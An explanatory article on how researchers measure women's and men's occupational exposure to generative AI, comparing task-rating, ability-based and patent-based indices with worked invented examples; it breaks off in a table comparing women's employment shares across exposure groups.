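# How reliable are gendered estimates of occupational exposure to generative AI?

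## How a gender gap in exposure is calculated

Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, can speed up some jobs greatly and others hardly at all. Economists define an occupation's *exposure* as the degree to which AI could perform its tasks or speed them up. Women and men tend to work in different occupations, so many researchers have asked whose jobs are more exposed, and official bodies disagree. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, placed 4.7% of women's jobs worldwide in its highest exposure category and 2.4% of men's, according to UN News (2025). *Algorithm and Eve*, an OECD policy brief on the United States and 21 European countries, found women and men about equally exposed.

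The two differ partly because of how researchers score jobs and partly because of how they add up the scores. The addition is simple enough to do by hand.

### Jobs as lists of tasks

Nearly every study treats an occupation as a set of tasks. A dental receptionist, for example, books appointments, sends reminders, takes payments and calms nervous patients. AI may help a lot with sending reminders but not at all with calming patients. Earlier researchers often asked experts whether a machine could take over a whole occupation. Scoring each task separately allows for a technology that transforms part of a job and leaves the rest unchanged.

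The lists of tasks come mostly from O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs in version 30.2. O\*NET also surveys workers about the importance, relevance and frequency of those tasks, and its *Task Ratings* file holds the results for 911 occupations. Under the definition that accompanies O\*NET's *Task Statements*, a task is "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and at least 3.0 on importance, and "supplemental" otherwise.

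International studies use ISCO, the International Standard Classification of Occupations, which groups jobs by their tasks and duties, according to the glossary of the EU training agency Cedefop. ISCO has four levels, and the most detailed has 436 occupations. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family doctor, who is coded 2 for professionals, 22 for health professionals, 221 for medical doctors and 2211 for generalist medical practitioners.

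ISCO has no equivalent of O\*NET's importance ratings, so ILO researchers counted every task in an occupation equally when they had a language model score ISCO's tasks, according to *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025). Other researchers apply American scores to other countries through a crosswalk, a table that matches the codes of one classification to those of another. But an IT developer in India may do rather different work from one in the United States, and some codes have no clean match. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, describe a Danish study that could examine only the occupations with a clean match.

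Lund and colleagues argue that a list of a job's tasks misses what connects them, such as judgment, trust and relationships with other people. If they are right, the scores are least reliable for jobs like nursing and teaching, which many women hold. The researchers behind the best-known scores concede that their analysis would largely fail if tasks describe people's work poorly.

### From task scores to an occupation's score

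The rubric comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), and much later work copies or adapts it. A rater, either a person or a language model, judges whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without a loss of quality. If a general chatbot alone could do that, the task has *direct exposure* and counts as 1. If the saving would need additional software or access to an organisation's systems, the task has *integration-dependent exposure* and counts as 0.5 in the researchers' preferred version of the score. Any other task counts as 0. The value of 0.5 is a convention, and Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can determine what it should be.

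Take an invented office clerk with three tasks. Drafting letters fills 35% of the clerk's time and scores 1. Entering data into the firm's own records fills 50% and scores 0.5, because a chatbot would need access to those records. Receiving visitors fills the remaining 15% and scores 0. The clerk's exposure is each score multiplied by its share of time:

(0.35 × 1) + (0.50 × 0.5) + (0.15 × 0) = 0.60

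With equal weights, the same three scores would average 0.50. Studies weight tasks differently. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, while Mouchel and colleagues used O\*NET's survey answers on frequency and relevance to estimate the share of working time each task takes. The choice of weights can produce odd results. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their scores make barbers look fairly exposed, which they attribute to ignoring how important each task is to the job. Adding O\*NET's importance ratings did not change their main findings much.

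A score of 0.60 means that tasks AI could speed up add up to 60% of the clerk's time, counting some of those tasks at half their time. It does not mean that AI will take over 60% of the clerk's work.

### From occupations to a gender gap

The last step brings in women and men. For each occupation, the researcher takes the share of all employed women who hold that job, subtracts the share of all employed men who hold it, and multiplies the difference by the occupation's exposure. The gap is the sum over all occupations:

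**gap = Σ (women's employment share − men's employment share) × exposure**

This gives the same answer as subtracting men's average exposure from women's, so a positive gap means that women's jobs are more exposed. The following example uses an invented economy with three occupations, including the clerk.

| Occupation | Exposure | Share of employed women | Share of employed men | Difference | Contribution to gap |
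|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0.60 | 30% | 10% | +20 points | +0.120 |
| Engineer | 0.45 | 20% | 50% | −30 points | −0.135 |
| Cook | 0.15 | 50% | 40% | +10 points | +0.015 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.000 |

Women's and men's average exposure are both 0.345, so the gap is zero, even though women are three times as likely as men to be clerks and men are two and a half times as likely as women to be engineers. The clerks raise women's average by almost the same amount as the engineers raise men's.

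Another way to calculate the gap is to compare the shares of women and men whose scores are above a cut-off. If "highly exposed" means a score above 0.5, only clerks qualify, so 30% of women and 10% of men are highly exposed, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the cut-off is 0.4, engineers qualify too, and the shares become 50% of women and 60% of men, a gap of 10 points in the other direction. The workers and their scores are the same in both cases. An average reflects how exposed each job is, but a cut-off only separates the scores above it from those below. An engineer at 0.45 is therefore counted the same as a cook at 0.15 when the cut-off is 0.5, and the same as a clerk when it is 0.4.

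The weights from the earlier step also affect these results. If the clerk's three tasks counted equally, the clerk would score 0.50, the average gap would fall to −0.02, and no one would score above 0.5.

Published studies report both averages and shares above a threshold, sometimes from a single set of scores. Eloundou and colleagues found an average exposure of 0.30 across American occupations with human raters. They also estimated that 80% of workers hold jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% hold jobs with at least half. The ILO's 4.7% and 2.4% are shares in a top category, while the OECD's finding of rough equality describes overall exposure. Both findings could be true of the same workforce, as in the invented example, though the two organisations also scored jobs differently.

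Murugan and colleagues applied the averaging version to 138 countries, using exposure scores from ILO researchers. In the Philippines, women averaged 0.296 and men 0.221, a gap of 0.075. In Pakistan, women averaged 0.197 and men 0.234, a gap of −0.037. The gap was also negative in India. Women in both countries do more of their paid work on farms and in household enterprises, where AI is less useful. But women were more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries.

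The formula always gives a woman and a man in the same occupation the same exposure score. The OECD's example is a female scientist in an entry-level post at a manufacturing plant and her more experienced male colleague, who get identical scores even though their daily work may be very different. The whole gap is therefore a *composition effect*, meaning that it arises only because women and men hold different jobs. If they held the same mix of jobs, every difference in the formula would be zero.

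The estimated gap therefore depends on how finely a study divides occupations. Murugan and colleagues had employment counts for 40 broad groups, one of which is health professionals. Doctors and nurses share that group and its score, so the estimate misses any difference between them in exposure or in the number of women employed. It also leaves out people without paid work, since the shares cover only the employed.

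Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, let the scores vary between countries. They had a language model rate 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 economies, because they reasoned that software can take over a task more easily where firms have digital records and connected systems. Women and men in the same occupation and country still share one score.

### Exposure, adoption, augmentation and displacement

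Exposure is only the first of four things, though readers often mistake it for a forecast of job loss. The example of a customer-service agent in a call centre shows how the four differ.

*Exposure* is a judgment about what AI could do. A rater sees that a call-centre agent spends much of the day looking up policies and writing replies, decides that a chatbot could halve the time these tasks take, and gives the job a high score. The job can get this score even if the call centre has no AI. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, in *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, calls such scores conjecture rather than measurement.

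*Adoption* is use, which starts when the employer buys a tool or the agent opens one on their own initiative. It depends on cost, training, company rules and habit as well as on what the technology can do. Adoption may also differ between women and men with the same exposure, and *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) documents this pattern within broad occupations in European workplaces.

*Augmentation* means that AI makes the agent more productive and the agent keeps the work. Murugan and colleagues cite a study of one large call centre where agents with generative AI resolved 15% more customer problems an hour. Newer and less skilled staff improved the most.

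*Displacement* means that AI does work people were paid to do, so that fewer of them have jobs or they earn less. The same 15% gain can lead to displacement. If the number of calls stays fixed, the centre needs about 13% fewer hours of labour to answer them, and it may cut staff or stop replacing people who leave. But the hours may stay the same or grow if quicker service brings in more customers, or persuades the company to offer support it used to think too expensive. A rater can't tell from a list of tasks which of these will happen.

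Eloundou and colleagues deliberately defined exposure without distinguishing augmentation from displacement. Garg and colleagues tried to separate the two for all kinds of automation, not only AI. They used a language model to sort tasks by whether the technology would mainly substitute for workers, mainly augment them, or could do both with neither clearly ahead. About half of all the exposed tasks fell into the last group, which suggests that even asking the model directly often doesn't produce a usable answer.

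Researchers can shift from one meaning of exposure to another. Murugan and colleagues state that their measure does not forecast adoption, wages or net job losses, but they then interpret the gap between women and men as a sign that AI may disrupt women's work more. The calculation cannot establish this, though it may turn out to be true.

### Where the scores come from

The calculation above works with any set of exposure scores, which researchers produce in several ways. Task ratings come from language models, workers or experts who judge each task against a rubric like the one above. Ability-based indices start from AI's progress in applications such as image recognition, link those applications to human abilities such as oral comprehension, and score each occupation by how much it relies on those abilities. Patent-based measures compare the text of AI patents with task descriptions; one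 version, by the economist Michael Webb, extracts word pairs such as "diagnose" and "disease" from patent titles and searches for them in O\*NET. Usage-based measures use logs of what people ask a chatbot to do, which record real behaviour but only on one company's platform.

These scores are on different scales. In the comparison by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the most exposed occupation scores 0.84 on Eloundou and colleagues' scale, 1.53 on a leading ability-based index and 100 on Webb's. Adding the same amount to every occupation's score leaves a gender gap unchanged, but doubling every score doubles the gap, so a gap of 0.075 on one index cannot be compared directly with a gap on another. Researchers can compare the direction of the gaps, and whether each is large relative to the spread of scores on its own index.

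The direction of the gap depends on the measure used. Task ratings mostly support the view that women's jobs are more exposed, while indices of abilities and patents give more support to the view that the gap is small or that men's jobs are more exposed. Some researchers doubt that the ranking matters much in itself, because a highly exposed job may be one where AI helps the worker and the employer still needs a person to do it.

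## The case that women's jobs are more exposed, based on task ratings

Generative AI is best at reading and writing. Women hold most of the office jobs that consist largely of these tasks, such as secretary, receptionist and payroll clerk. Men hold most of the jobs in construction and the manual trades, where a chatbot is of little use. Rating these jobs task by task should therefore show that women's jobs are more exposed, and researchers who rate tasks have mostly found this.

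### What raters had to decide

When Eloundou and colleagues wrote their rubric, three of the four worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They told raters to imagine a worker of average skill in the job who has a laptop, any software the task mentions and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model could accept up to 2,000 words of text and write a reply, but it had no information about the past year unless the worker supplied it.

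The test was whether AI could halve the time a task took at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work, such as the reader of a letter, would not notice or care that AI had helped. Each task got one of four labels.

| Label | What the rater concluded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The chatbot would not halve the time, or the result would be worse | 0 |
| E1, direct exposure | The chatbot alone would halve the time | 1 |
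| E2, integration-dependent exposure | The chatbot alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could | 0.5 |
| E3, exposure through images | The saving would need a system that can also view or create images | 0.5 |

The researchers merged E3 with E2 in their analysis and gave these tasks half weight, because someone would have to invest in additional tools before workers saved any time. They acknowledge that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could understand it easily, and when the researchers labelled tasks themselves, the tasks that met it were mostly those where AI could do the core of the work.

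Suppose a secretary normally takes 40 minutes to turn a manager's notes into a two-page letter. A chatbot produces a draft in seconds, and the secretary spends 15 minutes checking and correcting it. That saves more than half the time and the recipient won't mind, so the task is E1 and scores 1. Now suppose an electrician takes six hours to rewire a kitchen. A chatbot might save ten minutes by answering a question about wiring rules, but the rest of the job is physical, so the task is E0 and scores 0. The instructions to raters included a similar case, an inspector who repairs faulty products, with the explanation that more than half of the task requires physical work.

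Other tasks are harder to place. Raters were shown booking a restaurant table as an example of E2. Websites already make booking easy, so a chatbot alone adds little, but a developer could build a tool that makes the reservation on request. A secretary who books tables for clients would therefore score 0.5 on that task. The electrician has some exposure too, because writing a quote for a customer is much like writing a letter, but it takes up only a small part of the working week.

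### Who did the rating, and how far they agreed

The study covered 19,265 tasks from O\*NET and 2,087 broader "detailed work activities" that many occupations share. Eloundou and colleagues labelled the clearly physical activities themselves. Annotators experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models labelled the remaining activities and some of the tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated every pairing of a task with its occupation.

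The human annotators mostly saw an activity without knowing the occupation, which caused some odd results. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to a casino cashier, who does it in person, and to an online merchant, who does it on a screen. The researchers collected more labels where disagreement was large. They acknowledge that their annotators knew AI well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they may have misjudged work they had never done.

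Humans and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task had any exposure, direct or with extra software, for 82% of tasks. Humans put 47% of tasks in that group and GPT-4 put 56%, so two raters labelling at random in those proportions would agree only about half the time. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure for 81% of tasks, but this is only slightly more than chance would produce. Both gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so random labels would match about 75% of the time, mostly because both raters would say "no". When no exposure (E0), direct exposure (E1) and exposure with extra software (E2) were counted separately, humans and GPT-4 matched on 65.6% of tasks.

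The raters agreed fairly well about which tasks AI could speed up in some way, but poorly about which ones a chatbot could already speed up by itself. The argument that women's jobs are more exposed depends mainly on the first judgment, because it rests on the difference between desk work and manual work.

Later ratings show the same difference. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) used nine language models to score British jobs. It ranks occupations from least to most exposed and gives the average position of the workers in each of four skill groups. Senior managers and professionals are at the 69th percentile, and a group that combines junior managers, associate professionals and clerical workers is at the 65th. Skilled trades, personal services and sales are at the 29th, and machine operatives, elementary jobs and customer service jobs are at the 14th. The two upper groups are 37 points above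 the two lower ones on average. The models' ratings varied, but the gap is at least 31 points in all nine sets. This supports only part of the case, because many women work in personal services and sales, which are in one of the two less exposed groups.

### Which occupations scored high

GPT-4's ratings put clerical jobs among the most exposed. On the broadest version of the score, which fully counts tasks that depend on integrating the model with other software, every task of legal secretaries and administrative assistants was exposed. For correspondence clerks, who write and answer business letters, GPT-4's ratings imply that a chatbot alone could halve the time needed for 95% of tasks.

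Eloundou and colleagues list 34 occupations in which neither humans nor GPT-4 rated any task as exposed. They include stonemasons, roofers' helpers, diesel mechanics, power-line repairers and oil-rig labourers. Dishwashers and short-order cooks are also on the list, but most of the 34 are in construction, mining, repair and heavy machinery, where most workers are men.

Some jobs that men mostly hold also score very high. GPT-4 rated all the tasks of mathematicians as directly exposed, and 94% of those of blockchain engineers. The importance of programming in an occupation, as rated by O\*NET, was even more strongly associated with higher exposure than the importance of writing. The rubric gives high scores to work with text and code, whichever sex does it, so whether women or men are more exposed depends on how many of each do such work. There are far more secretaries, who are mostly women,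 than blockchain engineers.

Cerquitelli (2026), in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, compared occupations by who holds them and found that exposure to large language models is higher in female-dominated occupations, while exposure to AI innovation more broadly is higher in male-dominated ones. In male-dominated occupations, the exposed jobs tend to be skilled and well paid, whereas in female-dominated occupations, exposure is about the same in low-paid and high-paid jobs. Cerquitelli concludes that women in low-paid jobs may be the most vulnerable, because employers may use AI there to automate tasks and hold down wages. This conclusion also draws on earlier literature, and the exposure scores alone couldn't establish it.

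All these results depend on what the raters believed AI could do at the time. Mouchel and colleagues point out that employment analysts were still using the 2023 scores in 2026. In their updated rubric, raters imagine a chatbot that browses the web and uses ordinary office software with the same access as the worker. Under the 2023 instructions, arranging a meeting by checking five people's calendars would probably be E2, because a chatbot couldn't see the calendars. Under the 2026 instructions, it could be E1. Updating the rubric could therefore raise the scores of clerical jobs, but it wouldn't change those of roofers.

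### Pew's ratings of work activities

Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023) was the first widely read estimate of the US gender gap in exposure after ChatGPT appeared, and it used a simpler method. Pew's own researchers rated 41 general work activities, such as "getting information" and "handling and moving objects", rather than thousands of tasks, and discussed each one until they agreed. O\*NET scores the importance of each activity in each occupation from one to five. The researchers judged that 16 activities had high exposure to AI, 16 had medium exposure and nine had low exposure.

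The researchers judged some activities quickly and looked at the detailed tasks within others. "Performing for or working directly with the public" covers dancing and auditioning for roles, but also answering customers' questions and resolving their complaints. The researchers decided that most of these tasks were highly exposed and put the whole activity in the high group. They put "Coaching and developing others" in the low group because it depends on personal contact.

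Pew Research Center then compared how important the high- and low-exposure activities were in each occupation. For nannies, the high-exposure activities had an average importance of 2.36 and the low-exposure ones 3.03. For mechanical drafters, who prepare technical drawings, the figures were 3.28 and 2.36. Pew ranked 873 occupations this way and called the top quarter the most exposed. In 2022, 21% of employed women and 17% of employed men worked in those occupations. Pew attributed the difference to the types of jobs women and men hold.

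The gap is a modest four percentage points, which the method may explain. The top quarter mixes professional jobs, such as budget analysts and web developers, with clerical ones, such as data entry keyers. Workers in it earned $33 an hour on average, compared with $20 in the least exposed jobs. Each activity also has one exposure rating for the whole economy, so "getting information" is rated equally exposed whether a law clerk or a detective does it. The definition of AI included computer vision and other machine learning, so these ratings are weaker evidence about generative AI than those made with the 2023 rubric. Still, these ratings, made by a different group of raters starting from a different list, also show women as more exposed.

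### The ILO's index

Neither of these American efforts relied on people rating work they knew from experience. In 2025 the ILO and NASK, a Polish national research institute, published an index that brought workers in. Murugan and colleagues, who used it for their comparison of countries, describe how the researchers built it:

1. The international classification, ISCO, doesn't break jobs down into detailed tasks, so they used Polish occupational data that lists 29,753 tasks.
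2. They took a representative sample of 2,861 of these tasks and asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate them.
3. Experts reviewed the workers' answers and adjusted the scores.
4. The researchers trained a model on the adjusted scores and used it to predict the exposure of tasks across the whole list.
5. They combined the task scores into a score for each of ISCO's detailed occupations, which they could then apply to any country that uses the classification.

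The Polish workers judged a task's potential for automation, whereas the 2023 rubric asked whether AI could halve the time it takes. Asking workers helps because they know which parts of their job are awkward. But they may know less about AI, and the expert review makes up for this only if the experts are right. People rated fewer than one task in ten, so the rest of the index depends on how well the model learned from that sample.

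The index may also reflect how Poles work. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of Indian graduates, compared the ILO scores with two measures built on American data. Across 130 groups of Indian occupations, the ILO index had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.83 with the American measures, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The two American measures correlated at 0.92 with each other. So the Polish survey led to much the same ranking of jobs as American data did. But similar rankings can still produce different gender gaps if they disagree about a few large occupations in which women far outnumber men.

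The researchers sorted exposed occupations into bands, which they call gradients, according to how much of the work generative AI could affect. In high-income countries, the top band contains 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's, according to ITPro's *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI*. Worldwide, the top band contains 4.7% of women's jobs, and the band below it, for "significant" exposure, contains 5.7%. Together the two bands contain 10.4% of women's jobs and 7.5% of all jobs.

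The same two bands hold 17.1% of all jobs in high-income countries but only 1.1% in low-income countries. ITPro also reports that about a quarter of jobs worldwide are exposed, and 34% in high-income countries, but these figures cover every band, including jobs with only low exposure. Readers may not realise that the 9.6% of women's jobs cited in the same article covers only the highest band.

The jobs with the highest exposure include data-entry clerks, typists, bookkeeping clerks, statistical and finance clerks, and financial analysts. Software developers also have significant exposure. Cleaners, rubbish collectors and dentists are among the least exposed.

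The "three times" figure comes from the ratio of 9.6 to 3.5, which is about 2.7. ITPro's headline presents this as women being three times as likely to lose their jobs, but the index doesn't measure job losses. UN News reported that the ILO's researchers thought few jobs consist entirely of tasks AI could automate and that most exposed jobs would change instead of disappearing. In October 2026, when the index was 17 months old, International Business Times' *AI Could Change The Job Market Forever* (2026) still presented the figures as current, under a headline about women having "more to lose".

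### The 2026 brief and the comparison of countries

In March 2026 the ILO returned to the subject with a brief on generative AI and occupational segregation, the tendency of women and men to work in different occupations. It divides ISCO's 436 detailed occupations into three groups by the sex of their workers. People Matters' *Women face higher risks from Gen AI in the workplace, ILO report* lists 82 female-dominated occupations, 89 male-dominated ones and 266 mixed ones, which have substantial numbers of both women and men. These add up to 437, one more than the ISCO total. News accounts of the brief don't give the percentage of women at which an occupation counts as female-dominated, and a different cutoff would move occupations between the groups.

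Twenty-nine percent of female-dominated occupations are exposed to generative AI, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones. The relative gap is wider in the categories with the highest risk of automation, which include 16% of female-dominated occupations and 3% of male-dominated ones, according to Manila Bulletin's *ILO: Filipino women's jobs face higher exposure to GenAI* (2026).

These percentages appear to count occupations, not workers. If so, they represent about 24 of the 82 female-dominated occupations and 14 of the 89 male-dominated ones, with about 13 and 3 respectively in the top categories. Counting occupations gives one with a few thousand workers the same weight as one with millions, whereas a gap weighted by employment does not.

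Mixed occupations are exposed almost as often (28%) as female-dominated ones. On the broad measure, then, male-dominated occupations are unusually sheltered, but female-dominated ones are not unusually exposed. The stronger evidence that women's jobs are especially exposed is that 16% of female-dominated occupations fall in the top categories, compared with 3% of male-dominated ones.

The brief also finds that women are more exposed than men in 88% of the countries it compares. More than 40% of women's jobs are exposed in Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the Philippines and several small island states in the Pacific and the Caribbean. The ILO thinks this probably reflects the large share of women in services and the rapid spread of AI in those economies, according to HCAMag's *GenAI to hit women's jobs more than men's, ILO warns*. Exposure as researchers usually measure it does not depend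 on how widely AI has been adopted, so only the first explanation bears on it.

Murugan and colleagues counted 126 of 138 countries, which is almost the same share, at 91%, but this isn't independent confirmation because they used the ILO's scores. Their comparison adds a gap in average exposure, whereas the ILO's best-known figures are shares in a top band. In the median country, the gap between women's and men's average exposure was 13.7% of the country's overall exposure. Jamaica's gap is well above that, with an average of 0.317 for women and 0.228 for men.

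The same scores can therefore support both the finding that women in rich countries are nearly three times as likely as men to be in the most exposed jobs and the finding that women's average exposure is moderately higher than men's in a typical country. The two findings cover different countries, and the first compares the shares of women and men above a cut-off, while the second compares averages.

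Murugan and colleagues also compared their national scores with AI usage figures from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In all three, use was higher in countries with higher scores. A country whose score was 0.10 higher had about 12 times as much use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude per working-age person. This suggests that the scores reflect where AI is useful. But richer countries have both more office work and better access to AI, and national income alone explains 77% of the variation in exposure, so the test can't show whether the type of work or better access explains the higher use. It also compares only countries, so it doesn't show whether the women in an exposed occupation use AI.

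### Why clerical work drives the result

The ILO said in a statement that clerical jobs "face the highest exposure of all". The 2023 rubric by Eloundou and colleagues helps explain why. Its examples of direct exposure include writing and editing text, translating it, summarising documents and answering questions about them, which is close to a description of secretaries' work. Its examples of integration-dependent exposure include searching an organisation's own records, as many other clerks do.

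Clerks also have few tasks that lower their exposure scores. A hospital nurse writes notes and reads instructions, which AI may speed up, but also sets up ventilators and catheters, which a chatbot can't do. Nursing therefore gets a moderate score and clerical work a high one, though both involve a lot of text. For the same reason, care work, which also employs many women, doesn't raise women's exposure in the same way. Fortune (2025) noted that people tend to see jobs that depend on emotional labour, such as health aide, as safer from AI.

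The other half of the explanation is that many women do clerical work. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, scored every occupation on AI's potential to do its tasks, and clerical and administrative jobs were among the highest. That sector is more than 70% female and provides almost one in five of all women's jobs, according to Switzer's *Three charts that show how female-dominated jobs are actually the most exposed*, an article on an Australian finance site. If women were half of the workforce, those figures would mean that only about 8% of men's jobs were clerical. Any method that gives clerks a high score will therefore raise women's average much more than men's.

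The same pattern appears at the extremes of the Australian ranking. Of the 20 occupations most exposed to automation, 15 are female-dominated, including secretaries, receptionists, bookkeepers and payroll clerks. In five of them, at least 80% of workers are women. Another four are balanced, and only one, financial dealers, is male-dominated. Among the 20 least exposed occupations, 17 are male-dominated. These lists leave out the middle of the ranking, where most people work, so they make the contrast look sharper than an average over all workers would.

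Johnstone's *Australian government report warns women and graduates most at risk* describes a government report that names telemarketing, advertising and accountancy as exposed, along with clerical jobs. In the United States, a January 2026 study by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for the Governance of AI found that many of the roles most exposed to automation were clerical and administrative jobs that have long employed mostly women, according to TechRepublic's *AI Threat Is Greater in Jobs With Higher Shares of Women* (2026).

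The ILO's brief attributes women's concentration in these jobs to discriminatory norms, biased recruitment and promotion, and unequal responsibility for care, none of which exposure scores measure.

Clerical work explains less of the gender gap in exposure outside rich countries. White-collar work, which includes managers, professionals and technicians as well as clerks, accounts for 61% of American jobs. In India the share is 14%, and in Mozambique it is 5%, so those two countries have few clerical jobs for women to be concentrated in. Murugan and colleagues found that differences in the shares of women and men doing white-collar work explained 50.3% of the variation in the gender gap across countries. Adding sales workers raised this to 87.8%, so jobs in shops and markets matter a great deal for the comparison between countries, though they are seldom the main example in articles about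 AI and women.

The gap could also narrow in rich countries even if the scores of clerical jobs don't fall. The ILO also said that generative AI's growing abilities had raised the exposure of highly digitised jobs in media, software and finance. The highly exposed occupations that men dominate are mostly in computing, such as software developer and application programmer. Typists' scores have little room to rise because they are already near the top of the scale, so further increases for programmers would raise men's average more than women's.

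## The case that the gap is small or reversed, based on abilities and patents

When raters judge jobs task by task, secretaries and payroll clerks rank among the most exposed, which explains much of the gender gap. Other researchers have scored jobs by the human abilities they require and found women and men about equally exposed. On the best-known scores based on patent text, men's jobs are clearly more exposed.

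### Scoring jobs by the abilities they need

Felten, Raj and Seamans published the best-known ability-based index, the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), in 2021. They broke jobs down into abilities, such as written comprehension, oral expression or finger dexterity, instead of tasks. O\*NET lists 52 abilities and rates how important each one is in each occupation and what level of it the work requires. For example, a lawyer and a receptionist both need written comprehension, but the lawyer needs a higher level of it.

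Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, describe the method, which Seamans helped to create:

1. Start with a list of AI applications. Felten, Raj and Seamans took theirs from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They used ten applications that were advancing fast, including reading comprehension, translation, image recognition and abstract strategy games, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).
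2. Ask people in a survey how closely each application relates to each ability.
3. Add up each ability's ratings over all the applications.
4. Average these totals over the abilities that an occupation needs, with more weight on abilities that are important in the job and required at a high level.

Suppose there were only two abilities, and the survey totals were 5 for written comprehension and 1 for manual dexterity. O\*NET rates importance out of 5 and level out of 7. If written comprehension scores 4 out of 5 and 4.2 out of 7 for an office clerk, its weight is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If manual dexterity has a weight of 0.10, the clerk's raw score is:

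(5 × 0.48 + 1 × 0.10) ÷ (0.48 + 0.10) = 4.3

If electricians had a weight of 0.30 on written comprehension and 0.40 on manual dexterity, their score would be 2.7. Felten, Raj and Seamans then rescaled the scores of all 774 occupations so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1. The electricians' final score would probably be negative, which means only that the job is less exposed than average.

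The survey respondents never rated jobs, so their ideas about what secretaries or engineers do couldn't sway them, which is an advantage over task ratings. But they answered a vaguer question. An employer learns much less from whether image recognition is "related" to eyesight than from whether a chatbot could halve the time it takes to write a letter.

Clerical jobs rank as less exposed on the AIOE index than in GPT-4's task ratings, which put them among the most exposed. Sartor and colleagues averaged the language-model version of the AIOE scores across 22 families of American jobs. Computer and mathematical jobs came first at 1.45, followed by legal jobs at 1.39 and business and financial jobs at 1.19. Office and administrative support came ninth at 0.69, just behind architecture and engineering at 0.82.

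Professionals' averages are probably higher because their work requires stronger verbal and reasoning abilities than clerical work does. This does not necessarily make their work easier for AI to do. A clerk may need only moderate writing ability to send routine letters, which are the kind of writing chatbots do best.

### The OECD's finding of rough equality

The OECD brief *Algorithm and Eve*, which found women and men about equally exposed, almost certainly uses the AIOE or a close relative of it, though it doesn't name its index. It defines exposure as the overlap between the abilities an occupation requires and the technical abilities of AI, which is the idea behind the AIOE. The brief draws on a longer working paper by Lane (2024), *Who will be the workers most affected by AI?* The OECD economist Milanez (2026) named "AI exposure by Felten et al." as the key measurement tool in *Who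 Will Be Most Affected by AI?*, a set of slides on gender and AI.

The finding is based on a nearly flat trend line. The OECD gave 22 countries equal weight in its average, so Estonia counts as much as the United States. The employment figures are from 2022.

The OECD did find differences between women and men in particular groups of jobs. Women make up under 35% of chief executives, IT professionals, and science and engineering professionals, all among the most exposed groups, but more than half of business professionals, who are also highly exposed. The five occupations that Milanez lists as most exposed are all managerial, professional or associate professional, not clerical.

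Clerical jobs, such as keyboard clerk and customer service clerk, are also highly exposed. Most of these clerks are women, and the jobs don't usually require a degree. Teachers are about as exposed and are also mostly women, but most have degrees. Men without degrees often work as drivers, building workers or machine operators. Those jobs have little exposure to AI, although the OECD puts them at high risk from automation of all kinds.

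As in the invented economy of clerks and engineers, men's highly exposed jobs offset women's. The average doesn't show that the highly exposed men are largely engineers and executives, while the highly exposed women are largely clerks without degrees.

The gap between men's and women's exposure can also change while the scores stay the same. The OECD reports that women's share of chief executives rose from 25% to 32% between 2012 and 2022, and their share of science and engineering professionals from 27% to 31%. Since these jobs are among the most exposed, women's average exposure rises when they move into them from less exposed work. Part of any future increase in women's exposure might therefore come from women getting better jobs.

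### Scoring jobs by the text of patents

Patents offer a way to score jobs without asking people to rate them. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measured how much the text of patents overlaps with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. Webb extracted verb-object pairs from the titles of AI patents in Google's public patent data, which produced about 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*. Webb then did the same with about 18,000 O\*NET task descriptions, covering 964 occupations.

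In an example with invented numbers, a doctor's task is "examine patients and diagnose diseases". The software splits it into two pairs, *examine–patient* and *diagnose–disease*, and looks for similar pairs among those from the patents. Webb sorted the nouns into a hierarchy of meanings, so "diagnose cancer" can count as a match for "diagnose disease". If 80 of the 8,000 patent pairs (1.0%) match *diagnose–disease* and 16 (0.2%) match *examine–patient*, the task's score is the average, 0.6.

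Webb scored each occupation by averaging the scores of its tasks, with more weight on those that are more frequent, important and relevant. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports that occupations' scores range from 0 to 1.49, with a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The scores are percentages of patent pairs, so on average fewer than one pair in 200 matches an occupation's tasks. The doctor's task, at 0.6, would score well above the average occupation.

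A secretary's task, "answer letters", would score zero if no AI patent title contained a similar verb-noun pair, however well AI can answer letters. The score depends on what inventors had patented and on the words they chose for their titles.

### Women's share of exposed jobs on both measures

Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Women's Employment in Europe*, applied Webb's scores and an earlier index by Felten, Raj and Seamans to the same 16 European countries. The earlier index also links advances in AI applications to the abilities that jobs need. They sorted occupations, subdivided by sector, into ten groups from least to most exposed and calculated women's share of employment in each. The ranges in the table cover their figures for 2011 and 2019.

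| Exposure group | Women's share, ability-based index | Women's share, Webb's patent scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | 33–36% | 76–77% |
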